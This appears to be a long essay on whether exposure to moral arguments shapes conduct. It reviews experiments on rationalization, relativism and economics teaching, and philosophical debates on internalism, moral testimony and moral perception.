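Plato's young man misbehaves after hearing an argument, but people may also misbehave first and then look for an argument that excuses it. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* (Mulder and van Dijk, 2020) tested whether such excuses lead to further wrongdoing.

In their first experiment, 373 adults imagined a business dinner in China. Four people split a €40 bill, but the receipt showed only the total. Some participants imagined claiming their own €10 from their employer, while others imagined claiming the full €40. All participants then wrote a short argument. Whatever their own view, half had to argue that claiming the full amount was acceptable and half that it was not. Finally, they rated from 1 to 7 how inclined they would be to overclaim after a similar dinner in Jordan.

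People who wrote justifications scored about 1.1 points higher than those who wrote objections. The difference was about the same whether they had imagined cheating or being honest at the first dinner, so the arguments seem to have affected even people who had nothing to excuse.

In the second experiment, about 150 psychology students imagined that a supermarket cashier had given them €5 too much change, and that they had either kept it or handed it back. They then argued for or against keeping the money and said what they would do if a greengrocer gave them €10 too much. Arguing for keeping the money again made them more willing to keep it, by about a third of a point on a four-point scale. Among students who had imagined keeping the €5, the effect depended on moral identity, or how important being moral was to how they saw themselves. It was about one point for those with a weaker moral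 identity and almost zero for those with a stronger one.

In the third experiment, 109 business students could lie for real money. Each student told a partner which of ten ways of dividing €50 would earn the partner the most. Only the student knew how each option divided the money, and the most profitable lie would give the student all of it. In the first round, 85 percent lied. The students then wrote arguments for or against such lies and played again with a new partner.

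This time the arguments made no overall difference to whether students' lies became more or less extreme. Among students with a weaker moral identity, those given justifications went on to tell somewhat more extreme lies than those given objections, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. All 16 students who had told the truth in the first round told it again.

As with the meat documentary, the effect was clearer on what people said they would do than on what they did. The experiments also had no group that wrote nothing, so we can't tell whether the justifications made people less honest or the objections made them more honest. In the second case, the results would count in favour of moral argument.

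The task is much like a school debate in which the teacher assigns the sides. A pupil who has to argue for keeping the cash from a found wallet may talk herself into it. But she also has to hear the other side's reply, which these participants did not. A cautious teacher could have every pupil argue both sides.

### Relativism and cheating

Plato's young man ends up thinking that nothing is really honourable or shameful. A modern version of this conclusion is moral relativism, the view that moral standards hold only relative to a culture or a person. Moral absolutists think that at least some standards hold for everybody.

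*Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior* (Rai and Holyoak, 2013) tested whether reading a case for relativism makes people less honest. In one experiment, some participants read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation, and others read an absolutist argument against it. The relativist group was more likely to cheat to win a raffle than the absolutist group or a control group.

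The two texts differed in more than their view of morality, because one defended tolerating a practice that causes serious harm and the other condemned it. Readers of the first text might have cheated more because it made harming people seem acceptable. A second experiment reduced this problem by giving people only a definition of morality. Those who read an absolutist definition said they were less willing to commit petty theft than those who read a relativist one, but no one had a chance to steal.

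Other experiments of this kind have not replicated well. A well-known 2008 study reported that people cheated less on a task after listing the Ten Commandments. Nineteen laboratories repeated it with 4,674 participants and could not reproduce the result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*. Also in 2008, the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students who read a passage denying free will cheated more than others. Researchers who later followed their method closely were largely unable to reproduce that result.

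Neither replication tested relativism, so Rai and Holyoak's finding could still be correct. But all three studies rely on the assumption that a few minutes of reading about morality or responsibility can change how honestly people behave immediately afterwards, and the two failed replications make that less plausible.

The experiments also cannot show what happens to a pupil who hears relativism discussed over several years. A teacher who never treats any answer as better than another might teach relativism unintentionally, as critics of values clarification complained. A pupil who hears the case for returning the wallet and the case for keeping it, with no comment on either, may reasonably conclude that her teacher thinks the two cases are equally good.

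### Does studying economics make people selfish?

University economics allows a longer test, because students spend months or years working with textbook models that usually assume people care only about their own gains. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan gathered evidence that economists act more selfishly than other people, but they pointed out that selfish people might be more likely to choose economics.

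Dozens of studies followed. *The Moral Effects of Economic Teaching* (Etzioni, 2015) reports that most of them found worse behaviour or attitudes among economists and economics students. In one of the exceptions, Yezer and colleagues (1996) left envelopes containing money in classrooms, and the number returned suggested that economics students were less selfish than others.

*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) uses much better data for separating the effect of teaching from the effect of who enrols. Every semester, students at the University of Zurich decided whether to give about $4.20 to a fund for needy students and about $3 to a fund for foreign students. The data cover 96,783 of these decisions, made by 28,586 students over five semesters. The table shows how often students gave to at least one fund.

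| Stage of study | Economics and business students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| First semester, before any lectures | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| Basic stage (about two years, including the first semester) | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Doctoral study | 61.3% | 60.6% |

The economics and business students were already less generous before their first lecture, so university teaching cannot explain that part of the difference. The fall from 67 to 56 percent in the main stage may not be an effect of teaching either, because many students fail the exam that admits them to that stage, so the two figures describe different groups of people.

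Students also choose between economics and business at that point. In the main stage, economics students gave 66 percent of the time and business students 54 percent, although the economics students learned more of the theory that supposedly makes people selfish. The future business students had already given less in the basic stage.

Frey and Meier compared each student's decisions with the same student's earlier ones and found no sign that further economics teaching reduced giving. This comparison relies on the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once, and its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest decline. It is still much better evidence than comparing beginners with graduates.

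Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, had students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst play games for real money at the start and end of a semester to measure how self-interested they were. The 207 students came from four microeconomics courses and a nutrition course (Girardi, 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). The economics students started out slightly less generous, but over the semester they changed about as much as the nutrition students did. The study could easily have missed a small effect, since only 46 of the 202 students in an earlier version of the sample were taking nutrition (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019, slides for *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*).

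*Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) describes a study that came closer to random assignment. Chen and colleagues (2021) used the cut-offs in China's college admissions system. Applicants who just make a cut-off are very similar to those who just miss it, so later differences between them probably come from what they studied. Chen and colleagues found no difference between economics students and others in games involving sharing and trust.

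Petersen and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their own 2010 experiment in Berlin, in which 218 students of business or social work, in either their first or final terms, divided money with strangers. First-term business students were about twice as likely as first-term social work students to keep everything, and final-term business students were about three times as likely. Petersen and colleagues attribute the difference roughly equally to teaching and to who enrols. But the first-term and final-term students were different people, and the Zurich figures show how misleading such a comparison can be. Studies that deal with this problem have found little or no effect of teaching.

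One short lesson does seem to have made students less likely to vote. Frey and Meier mention an experiment by Blais and Young (1999), who during a national election campaign gave Canadian students a ten- to twelve-minute introduction to an economic model of voting. The lesson reduced their turnout by seven percentage points.

In its simplest form, the model says that a self-interested person should vote only if:

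*p* × *B* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *B* is what the voter gains if her side wins, and *C* is the cost of voting. If *p* is one in a million and *B* is worth $10,000 to her, the expected gain is one cent, which is less than the bus fare to the polls. The students heard a clever argument that something most people consider a duty is pointless, and its conclusion happened to favour the easier course. This is close to what Plato feared. A fuller discussion would have covered whether people vote only for their own benefit.

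### Which questions should a teacher leave open?

Plato reduced the danger by restricting who may argue, whereas Hand would restrict which questions teachers leave open. In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), he bases his distinction between settled and open questions on the philosopher of education Robert Dearden's principle that a question is open only if people can reasonably disagree about it. The number of people who disagree doesn't matter, because otherwise schools would have to treat racism as an open question if enough people were racist.

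Basic moral rules, such as those against stealing, bear on whether someone may keep the cash from a found wallet. In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), Hand justifies such rules by the problems of living together. People want many of the same scarce things, have limited sympathy for strangers, and are similar enough in strength to threaten one another. Cooperation would keep breaking down unless most people accepted rules against stealing, cheating and violence, so everybody has a reason to support them.

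The class can still discuss objections, such as the owner's carelessness, but the teacher should not leave pupils thinking the two sides are equally strong.

Under this principle, whether to eat meat is an open question, because people can agree that animal suffering matters and still disagree about how much it matters compared with human interests, or about whether one person's purchases make any difference. A teacher should therefore present the best case on each side without steering the class. But a teacher who gave weight to philosophers' broad agreement about factory-farmed meat might treat that narrower question as settled, so two careful teachers could apply the same principle and plan different lessons.

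An obvious objection to this is that somebody has to decide which questions are settled before the lesson begins. Hand can reply that no teacher can avoid this decision. A teacher who leaves every question open has decided that none are settled, and in effect tells her pupils that the case against stealing is no stronger than the case against eating ham.

That is a good reply, but it doesn't show that teachers will decide well. Many British and American teachers in 1950 would have considered it settled that gay relationships are wrong. Hand has argued that schools should now teach, as a settled matter, that there is nothing wrong with them. His principle would have helped a teacher in 1950 only if she had examined the usual reasons for that earlier view and noticed how weak they were.

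Directive teaching includes a safeguard, because pupils hear the justification and may notice if it is bad. This works only if pupils can raise their own objections and the teacher takes those objections seriously. A teacher who presents only weak objections with prepared replies may protect a mistaken belief as effectively as McGuire protected the belief in yearly chest X-rays.

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If a teacher wrongly treats whether stealing is wrong as an open question, her pupils will still learn from parents, friends and the law that it is. If she wrongly teaches a prejudice as settled, parents and friends may well repeat it, since she probably learned it from people like them. So when she is unsure whether a question is settled, she should usually leave it open.

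### When is the risk real?

None of these experiments tested Plato's claim about age. The participants were mostly undergraduates and older adults, with no children for comparison. Plato's young man was vulnerable because he believed in justice and honour only on the lawgiver's word, so once the lawgiver was refuted he had no reason to believe in them. Preschoolers who say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, because it hurts, have a reason of their own. The danger may depend more on a person's reasons for a conviction than on their age. Delaying exposure also has a drawback, because someone who first meets a serious objection at thirty has had no practice in answering one.

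The effect of an opposing argument also depends on its quality. A weak argument that the class refutes will probably do no harm, and may even strengthen pupils' convictions. A good argument may show them that they were wrong. The risky arguments are plausible ones that can be answered, but that the class doesn't answer before the lesson ends. Examples are "The shop is insured" and the calculation that persuaded some of the Canadian students not to vote. Time to think seems to help people tell strong arguments from weak ones, so a teacher should either leave enough time for a reply or return to the question in the next lesson.

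The learner's own interest may matter most. In Plato's story, the refutation weakens the beliefs that were holding the young man's existing desires in check. Students who act on an argument against eating meat give up something they enjoy, so it is of little use as an excuse, whereas those who act on an argument for keeping extra change gain money. Mulder and van Dijk's results tentatively suggest that self-serving arguments have more influence on people who care less about being moral. A pupil who cares little about being moral, has a stranger's wallet in her bag and has heard only the case for keeping the money is at much greater risk of behaving badly than a classmate who discusses an imaginary wallet and hears both sides.

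## What does the claim assume about moral knowledge and motivation?

When Hand treats some moral questions as settled, he assumes that some moral arguments are better than others. Anyone who expects arguments to form good conduct has to assume this too, along with several other things that philosophers dispute. They have to assume that people tend to act on what they judge right, and that people need the reasons for a moral view as well as the view itself. They also have to assume that those reasons can be put into words, and that a pupil can choose freely among alternatives her teacher picked.

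### Judgment moves the will

An argument for returning a wallet may change a pupil's judgment, but her conduct will change only if that judgment motivates her. Motivational internalists think a moral judgment necessarily motivates, at least to some degree. Externalists think it usually does but needn't, because the motivation comes from something else, such as a desire to do what is right.

Plato may have held a much stronger view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), J. L. Mackie read him as saying that anyone who knows what is good will pursue it, whatever else she wants. That would explain why Plato trusted his philosopher-kings with unchecked power. It would also mean that any argument that gave someone moral knowledge would guarantee good conduct. Philosophers today apparently all reject this view, and most internalists claim only that moral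 judgment brings some motivation, which may be weak.

The philosopher Michael Smith argued for internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994) by looking at what happens when people change their minds. Suppose a man plans to vote for a libertarian party because he thinks he ought to, and a friend convinces him that he ought to vote for the social democrats instead. If he is good and strong-willed, he will now want to do so. Smith asks why motivation follows judgment so reliably in such people.

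An internalist can answer that moral judgments by their nature motivate people, at least rational people. Externalists usually appeal to a separate desire to act morally, as Sergio Tenenbaum notes of philosophers who think moral facts are natural facts. Smith objects that this gives good people the wrong motive, which he calls a fetish. The voter would care about poverty or freedom only because caring about them was right, whereas good people care about such things directly.

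Hallvard Lillehammer, in *Smith on moral fetishism* (1997), replies that wanting to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is not fetishistic, and that direct concern is not always morally better. This seems correct. A pupil who can't stand the wallet's owner may return it only because doing so is right, and that hardly counts against her. Lillehammer also thinks externalists can explain the reliable link between moral judgment and motivation without making this desire basic. For example, the same thing might change both, as when a pupil pictures the owner searching his pockets.

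The main argument against internalism concerns the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgments but doesn't care about them. David Brink argued that such a person is possible, which internalists have to deny. James Lenman objects in *The Externalist and the Amoralist* that it is a mystery how someone who believes an act is good but doesn't care at all differs from someone without the belief. Other internalists say that the amoralist uses moral words in "inverted commas". When she says that keeping a lost wallet is wrong, she means only that other people call it wrong.

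Researchers have looked for real amoralists, with unclear results. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) describes a survey by Shaun Nichols in which most people said that psychopaths can understand moral requirements without being motivated by them. Adina Roskies pointed to patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes, who pass tests of moral reasoning but seem unmoved by moral considerations. Her critics doubt both that these patients have moral beliefs and that they lack moral motivation. Björklund and colleagues note a general worry that people interpret such cases according to the theory they already hold.

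Many internalists also now accept that depression or exhaustion can stop a moral judgment from motivating someone. They claim only that moral judgment necessarily motivates people who are rational, or psychologically normal, or who see the situation clearly.

This dispute has limited practical importance for a teacher. Internalists can deny that an unmoved pupil really judged that she should return the wallet, but she still won't return it. Externalists can accept that moral judgments usually motivate people. Brink points out that if sympathy is as deep-seated and widespread as the Scottish philosopher David Hume thought, the vast majority of people will have some desire to meet moral demands that concern others.

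The claim about moral learning needs only this ordinary connection between judgment and motivation, but the connection must be fairly strong. Many of the Riverside students who judged eating meat unethical still bought it, so even if judgment *necessarily* brings some motivation, that motivation can be too weak to change what people buy.

### Better arguments tend to win

The claim assumes that some arguments are better than others and that the better ones tend to be more persuasive. If bad arguments persuade people as easily as good ones, a teacher who presents several arguments is leaving her pupils' conduct to chance. What makes an argument better depends on what moral judgments are.

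| View | What a moral judgment is | What makes an argument better | Who should come to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | A belief that can be true whatever people think | It gives stronger grounds for thinking its conclusion true | Everybody, apart from errors and bias |
| Expressivism | An attitude, such as approval | It corrects factual mistakes and makes a person's attitudes more coherent | People whose attitudes are similar enough to begin with |
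| Relativism | A belief about what a certain set of standards requires | It follows from those standards | People who share the standards |

In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*, Brink (1989) thinks everyone starts out as a moral realist. We talk as if moral claims can be true or false, we regard some people as more morally perceptive than others, and we think views about slavery have improved as well as changed. He thinks people give up realism only if they decide its commitments are untenable.

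*Moral Skepticism* (2014) lists persistent disagreement among the grounds for doubting that anyone has moral knowledge, even for people who aren't sceptical about anything else. Mackie argued that moral disagreement is easier to explain if there are no moral facts. He thought that scientists disagree because their evidence is incomplete, but that people disagree about monogamy because they live in different ways. In his view, they approve of monogamy because they practise it, rather than the other way round.

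Brink (1984), in *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness*, replies that people could in principle resolve genuine moral disputes by making their beliefs more coherent. For example, a pupil who thinks careless owners deserve to lose their money, but would want her own lost purse back, has to give up one of these attitudes to be coherent. This reply may be enough to defend realism, but it offers little to a teacher, because a dispute that people could resolve in principle may remain unresolved after the lesson, or even after the lifetimes of the teacher and pupils.

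Smith tried to explain moral truth in terms of agreement. In *The Moral Problem*, he argued that something is desirable only if everyone would want it once their desires had survived all reasoned criticism. Such criticism corrects false beliefs, gets people to imagine vividly what they want, and makes their desires more general and coherent. Smith needed everyone to converge because otherwise two people's desires could survive this criticism and still differ, which would lead to relativism. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024), he describes this route as a dead end. He still thinks morality is objective, but now hopes to show this from what it takes to be an agent.

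Expressivists don't need convergence to call one argument better than another. Smith, who rejects expressivism, agrees with its defenders that people are under rational pressure to make their basic desires more general, coherent and unified. An expressivist teacher can therefore criticise a pupil who condemns theft from her friends but not from strangers.

A teacher will find it harder to criticise a pupil who is consistently selfish. Suppose he says that finders should always keep what they find, and accepts that this applies when he loses something. A realist can say that he is mistaken. An expressivist can disapprove and try to change his attitude, but cannot accuse him of incoherence. A relativist can say that he breaks his society's rules, but cannot criticise him if the relevant standards are his own.

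If better arguments only make people more coherent, exposure to arguments could make them reliably selfish as easily as reliably honest. The claim therefore assumes either that moral realism is true or that learners share enough common ground. Learners have plenty of common ground on whether to return a wallet, since hardly anyone really accepts losing their own. They have less on how much animal suffering matters, so an expressivist has less reason to expect them ever to agree about it.

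None of these theories implies that the better argument usually persuades. Even if there are moral truths, people may be bad at finding them, as they were for centuries at finding the causes of disease. An expressivist may find that her pupils would rather keep incoherent attitudes than give up something they enjoy.

### The learner must grasp the reasons

The claim assumes that pupils would lack something important if their teacher just told them the right answer to save time, even if they believed her.

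The philosopher Alison Hills gives the best-known account of what would be missing. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses "pure moral testimony", which means being told a moral view without any reasons for it. Most people would take a friend's word that animals can suffer. It seems odd to take the friend's word that eating meat is wrong without asking why, even though the friend might be right about both.

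Hills thinks that testimony can provide moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which consists of a set of abilities. In the wallet example, a pupil who understands why she should return it can usually:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why she should return it
2. explain why in her own words
3. conclude that she should return it from the fact that it still belongs to the owner
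4. reach a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as one where a cashier has given her the shop's money by mistake
5. give the right reason when told that she should return the wallet
6. give the right reason when told that she should return the change.

Abilities like these come with practice. Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases and act for the right reasons. She imagines a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to. Unlike Kant's self-interested merchant, he may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes the act right, so on her view his act has no moral worth.

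If Hills is right, discussion has an advantage over bare rules and corrected examples, which provide verdicts without reasons. But hearing arguments is not enough, because a pupil can accept a reason on trust as easily as a conclusion. A pupil who has memorised "it still belongs to him" may repeat it confidently and still not see that it applies to the extra change. To acquire Hills's fourth and sixth abilities, she has to work on cases nobody has explained to her.

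Other philosophers defend deferring to people with better judgment. Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. When women he knows call a man sexist for reasons he can't see, Jones thinks he should take their word for it. Paulina Sliwa argues that the typical examples of moral deference seem odd for reasons other than the deference itself. Someone who has to ask whether killing innocent people is wrong is alarmingly ignorant, and someone who asks whether eating meat is wrong will struggle to find a reliable adviser because the question is so controversial.

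Julia Markovits argues that acting on testimony can have moral worth. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it has a good reason to take it, even if she can't explain how it works. Hills answers that the doctor still has expertise the patient lacks, and that the same is true of the person who gives moral advice.

Hills herself accepts that children may trust moral testimony and that some adults with poor judgment should. She compares these adults to a person who can't stop after one glass of wine and so shouldn't imitate the temperate person who can. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that understanding is better than knowledge taken from others, but points out that this doesn't make relying on others bad or show that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further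 and argues that testimony can itself provide understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks moral decisions are personal in a way that mathematical and engineering problems are not. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he describes a man called Adam who has to decide whether doctors should keep trying to save his father, who is in a coma. If they stop, the father's organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows it, and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam has been shallow, though nobody would say so of a man who used an app to calculate his mortgage payments. The decision and any later remorse belong to Adam, whoever gave the advice.

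Sparrow accepts that asking for advice can be a way of taking a decision seriously. But he thinks theoretical advice, whose value doesn't depend on who gives it, too often fails to move people. He thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. If he is right, a printed list of arguments lacks the influence of a speaker with that experience. A classmate who once lost her bus money may persuade the others more than a better argument on a worksheet, although her story adds little to the logic of the case.

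The claim needs something like Hills's view if good conduct means acting for the right reasons. If it means only doing the right thing, a pupil who trusts a wise teacher may do as well as one who understands why it is right, at least until the trusting pupil meets a case the teacher never mentioned.

### Moral knowledge can be put into arguments

A teacher can't explain every reason for her moral judgments, and some philosophers think the most important reasons can't be put into an argument.

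In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell compares virtue to perception. He describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require of her. He argues that no set of principles could capture what she knows, because however carefully they were drafted, following them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. On his account, she also doesn't weigh a friend's distress against a party she would like to attend, because once she sees the distress properly, the party no longer counts as a reason.

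On this view, someone who hears every argument and remains unmoved has failed to see something. McDowell thinks others can help him see it, roughly as they would help someone to whom jazz sounds like a mess. They can compare cases, choose their words carefully and draw attention to details. But if he still doesn't see it, they haven't shown that he contradicts himself.

In *The Idea of Perfection* (1964), the philosopher Iris Murdoch describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law rude and childish, but always behaves perfectly towards her. Over time she reflects that she may be snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. She comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and youthful. Her outward conduct hasn't changed, and nobody has given her an argument about what to do, but Murdoch thinks she has made moral progress by paying fair and loving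 attention to her daughter-in-law.

The mother does give herself a reason to look again, namely that she may be jealous. So argument can still play a part, by showing people where their view may be distorted. In the wallet lesson, a teacher might ask pupils to imagine the owner's evening in detail. Neither McDowell nor Murdoch would regard this exercise as inferior to reasoning.

The American philosopher Peter Railton explains how people might learn to perceive in this way. Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, argues that they acquire moral understanding by the same general processes they use to learn about the physical and social world. They form expectations about what will happen and how good or bad it will be, including for other people, and adjust them when they turn out wrong. The simplest models of such learning use this rule:

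new expectation = old expectation + *r* × (outcome − old expectation)

Here *r*, a number between 0 and 1, is how fast the learner adjusts. Suppose a girl expects keeping a classmate's pen to feel like +4, but when she sees him crying, keeping it feels like −6. If *r* is 0.2, her expectation falls to 4 + 0.2 × (−6 − 4) = 2. After a second such episode it is 0.4, and after a third it is about −0.9. Keeping other people's things now seems unattractive to her, though nobody has given her a reason. In Railton's own account, people can also learn by imagining outcomes and other people's points of view.

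He thinks such learning can produce intuitions that are more intelligent than the arguments people give for them. His evidence includes informal polls of his ethics students about runaway trolley cases. In each case below, five people will die unless someone acts in a way that kills one.

| Case | What the person does | Should do it | Would trust a friend less for doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Diverts the trolley towards one worker | 85% | 18% |
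| Footbridge | Pushes a large man into its path | 41% | 78% |
| Wave | Waves five workers to safety, which leads another man to step onto the track | 87% | 13% |
| Beckon | Beckons a large man into its path | 42% | 79% |
| Bus | Pushes a large man onto a suicide bomber | 70% | 20% |

Students reject Beckon about as often as Footbridge, though nobody touches the victim in Beckon, and most accept the violent push in Bus. This counts against the common explanation that people reject Footbridge because they recoil from using force. Railton suggests that students are picturing what sort of person could do each thing. Someone who can calmly beckon a stranger to his death is probably callous, and so less trustworthy. The students apparently responded to this without being able to say so.

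These were classroom polls of around 40 students who saw each other's answers, so the results are suggestive at best. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes the more basic objection that philosophers need to give reasons for trusting an intuition before they rely on it in an argument, even if a sophisticated learning process produced it.

Railton also gives explicit discussion a role. He asked his students whether a driverless car should swerve into a wall, killing its passenger, to save five pedestrians, and 38 percent said yes. At the next class he asked where they had imagined themselves, and two-thirds said inside the car. After they saw this result, 57 percent agreed that the car should swerve, and a week later 63 percent did. They had only noticed whose point of view they had taken, without hearing any new argument about the value of lives.

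This supports a more modest version of the assumption. Much of what a good person knows probably comes from experience, and nobody could write all of it down. Railton (2022) says the same about machines in *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, noting that nobody has an "ethical algorithm" to program into them. But arguments and questions can correct what experience has taught. If McDowell, Murdoch and Railton are broadly right, the claim is wrong insofar as it treats exposure to arguments as the main source of good conduct, and more plausible if it treats arguments as a way to revise what people have already learned.

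### Who chose the alternatives?

Exposure to arguments for alternatives leaves the learner free to decide, but somebody has to choose the alternatives. If a teacher asks only whether someone who finds a wallet should take it to the office or look for the owner, every pupil can choose freely, and the owner will get his wallet back either way.

The American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this kind of power in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They argued that people exercise power by keeping issues off the agenda as well as by winning decisions. A teacher can do the same by omitting an option or by giving only weak arguments for it.

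A teacher who chooses which options pupils consider does not coerce them as Kiener defines coercion, because the teacher uses no force or threats. But in one respect, this can limit freedom more than a threat does. A child whose father threatens her knows what he wants and can decide to defy him, while a pupil can't defy a teacher by choosing an option she has never thought of.

The usual defence of choosing which options to teach is that no list of options is neutral. Railton points out that everybody learns from a skewed sample of experience, because they are born into a particular family and position in society. A teacher who refuses to choose leaves the choice to parents, friends and advertisers. This is true, but it justifies only choosing the options, not choosing them to produce a particular answer.

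Railton's example of changing attitudes to gay people shows how much the sample matters. For a long time, gay people faced penalties for being open, so many heterosexual people didn't know they had gay friends and colleagues. These heterosexual people could have discussed the subject freely and courteously and still have lacked the most relevant experience. Attitudes changed quickly once gay people became more open, often at great personal sacrifice. Railton thinks people can reduce such biases by comparing their intuitions and asking where they came from, though this works best if they have had different experiences.

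Children can also go beyond the options adults give them. Railton cites research on "independent vegetarians", who refuse meat from about the age of six although their families eat it. These children are more likely than children from vegetarian families to say they want to reduce animals' suffering.

So it would be unreasonable to require that nobody influenced the learner's options. A better test is whether pupils can add options, question the teacher's selection and reach a conclusion she didn't expect. The class that discussed the wallet passes, since pupils themselves argued for leaving it on the floor and for keeping the cash. A teacher who steers openly on a settled question, as Hand recommends, can also pass most of the test, because her pupils know what she thinks and can challenge her reasons. A teacher fails if she claims to be neutral but has arranged the options so that only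 one conclusion looks sensible. Her pupils may still behave well, but in large part because of the options she chose, so her method differs less from forcing them than it appears to.

### Which assumptions can be weakened?

The claim assumes that learners already care about something the arguments appeal to, and that there is a standard that makes some conclusions better than others, not just more consistent. It doesn't require that moral judgements necessarily motivate people or that the list of options be neutral. It is easiest to defend for basic norms such as honesty, where most people start with similar concerns and an expressivist can accept much the same lesson as a realist.

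If the claim assumes less about moral knowledge, it may have to assume more about motivation. On McDowell's view, anyone who sees a situation as a kind person does will be moved to act well, but arguments alone may never get someone to see it that way. If moral knowledge consists of ordinary beliefs, arguments can convey it more easily, but the beliefs may not move people to act. Smith tried to avoid this choice in *The Moral Problem*. He treated moral judgments as beliefs about reasons, which arguments can change, and held that rational people are moved by them. But those beliefs could be true only if ideally rational people would want the same things, and Smith no longer thinks his original argument can show that they would.
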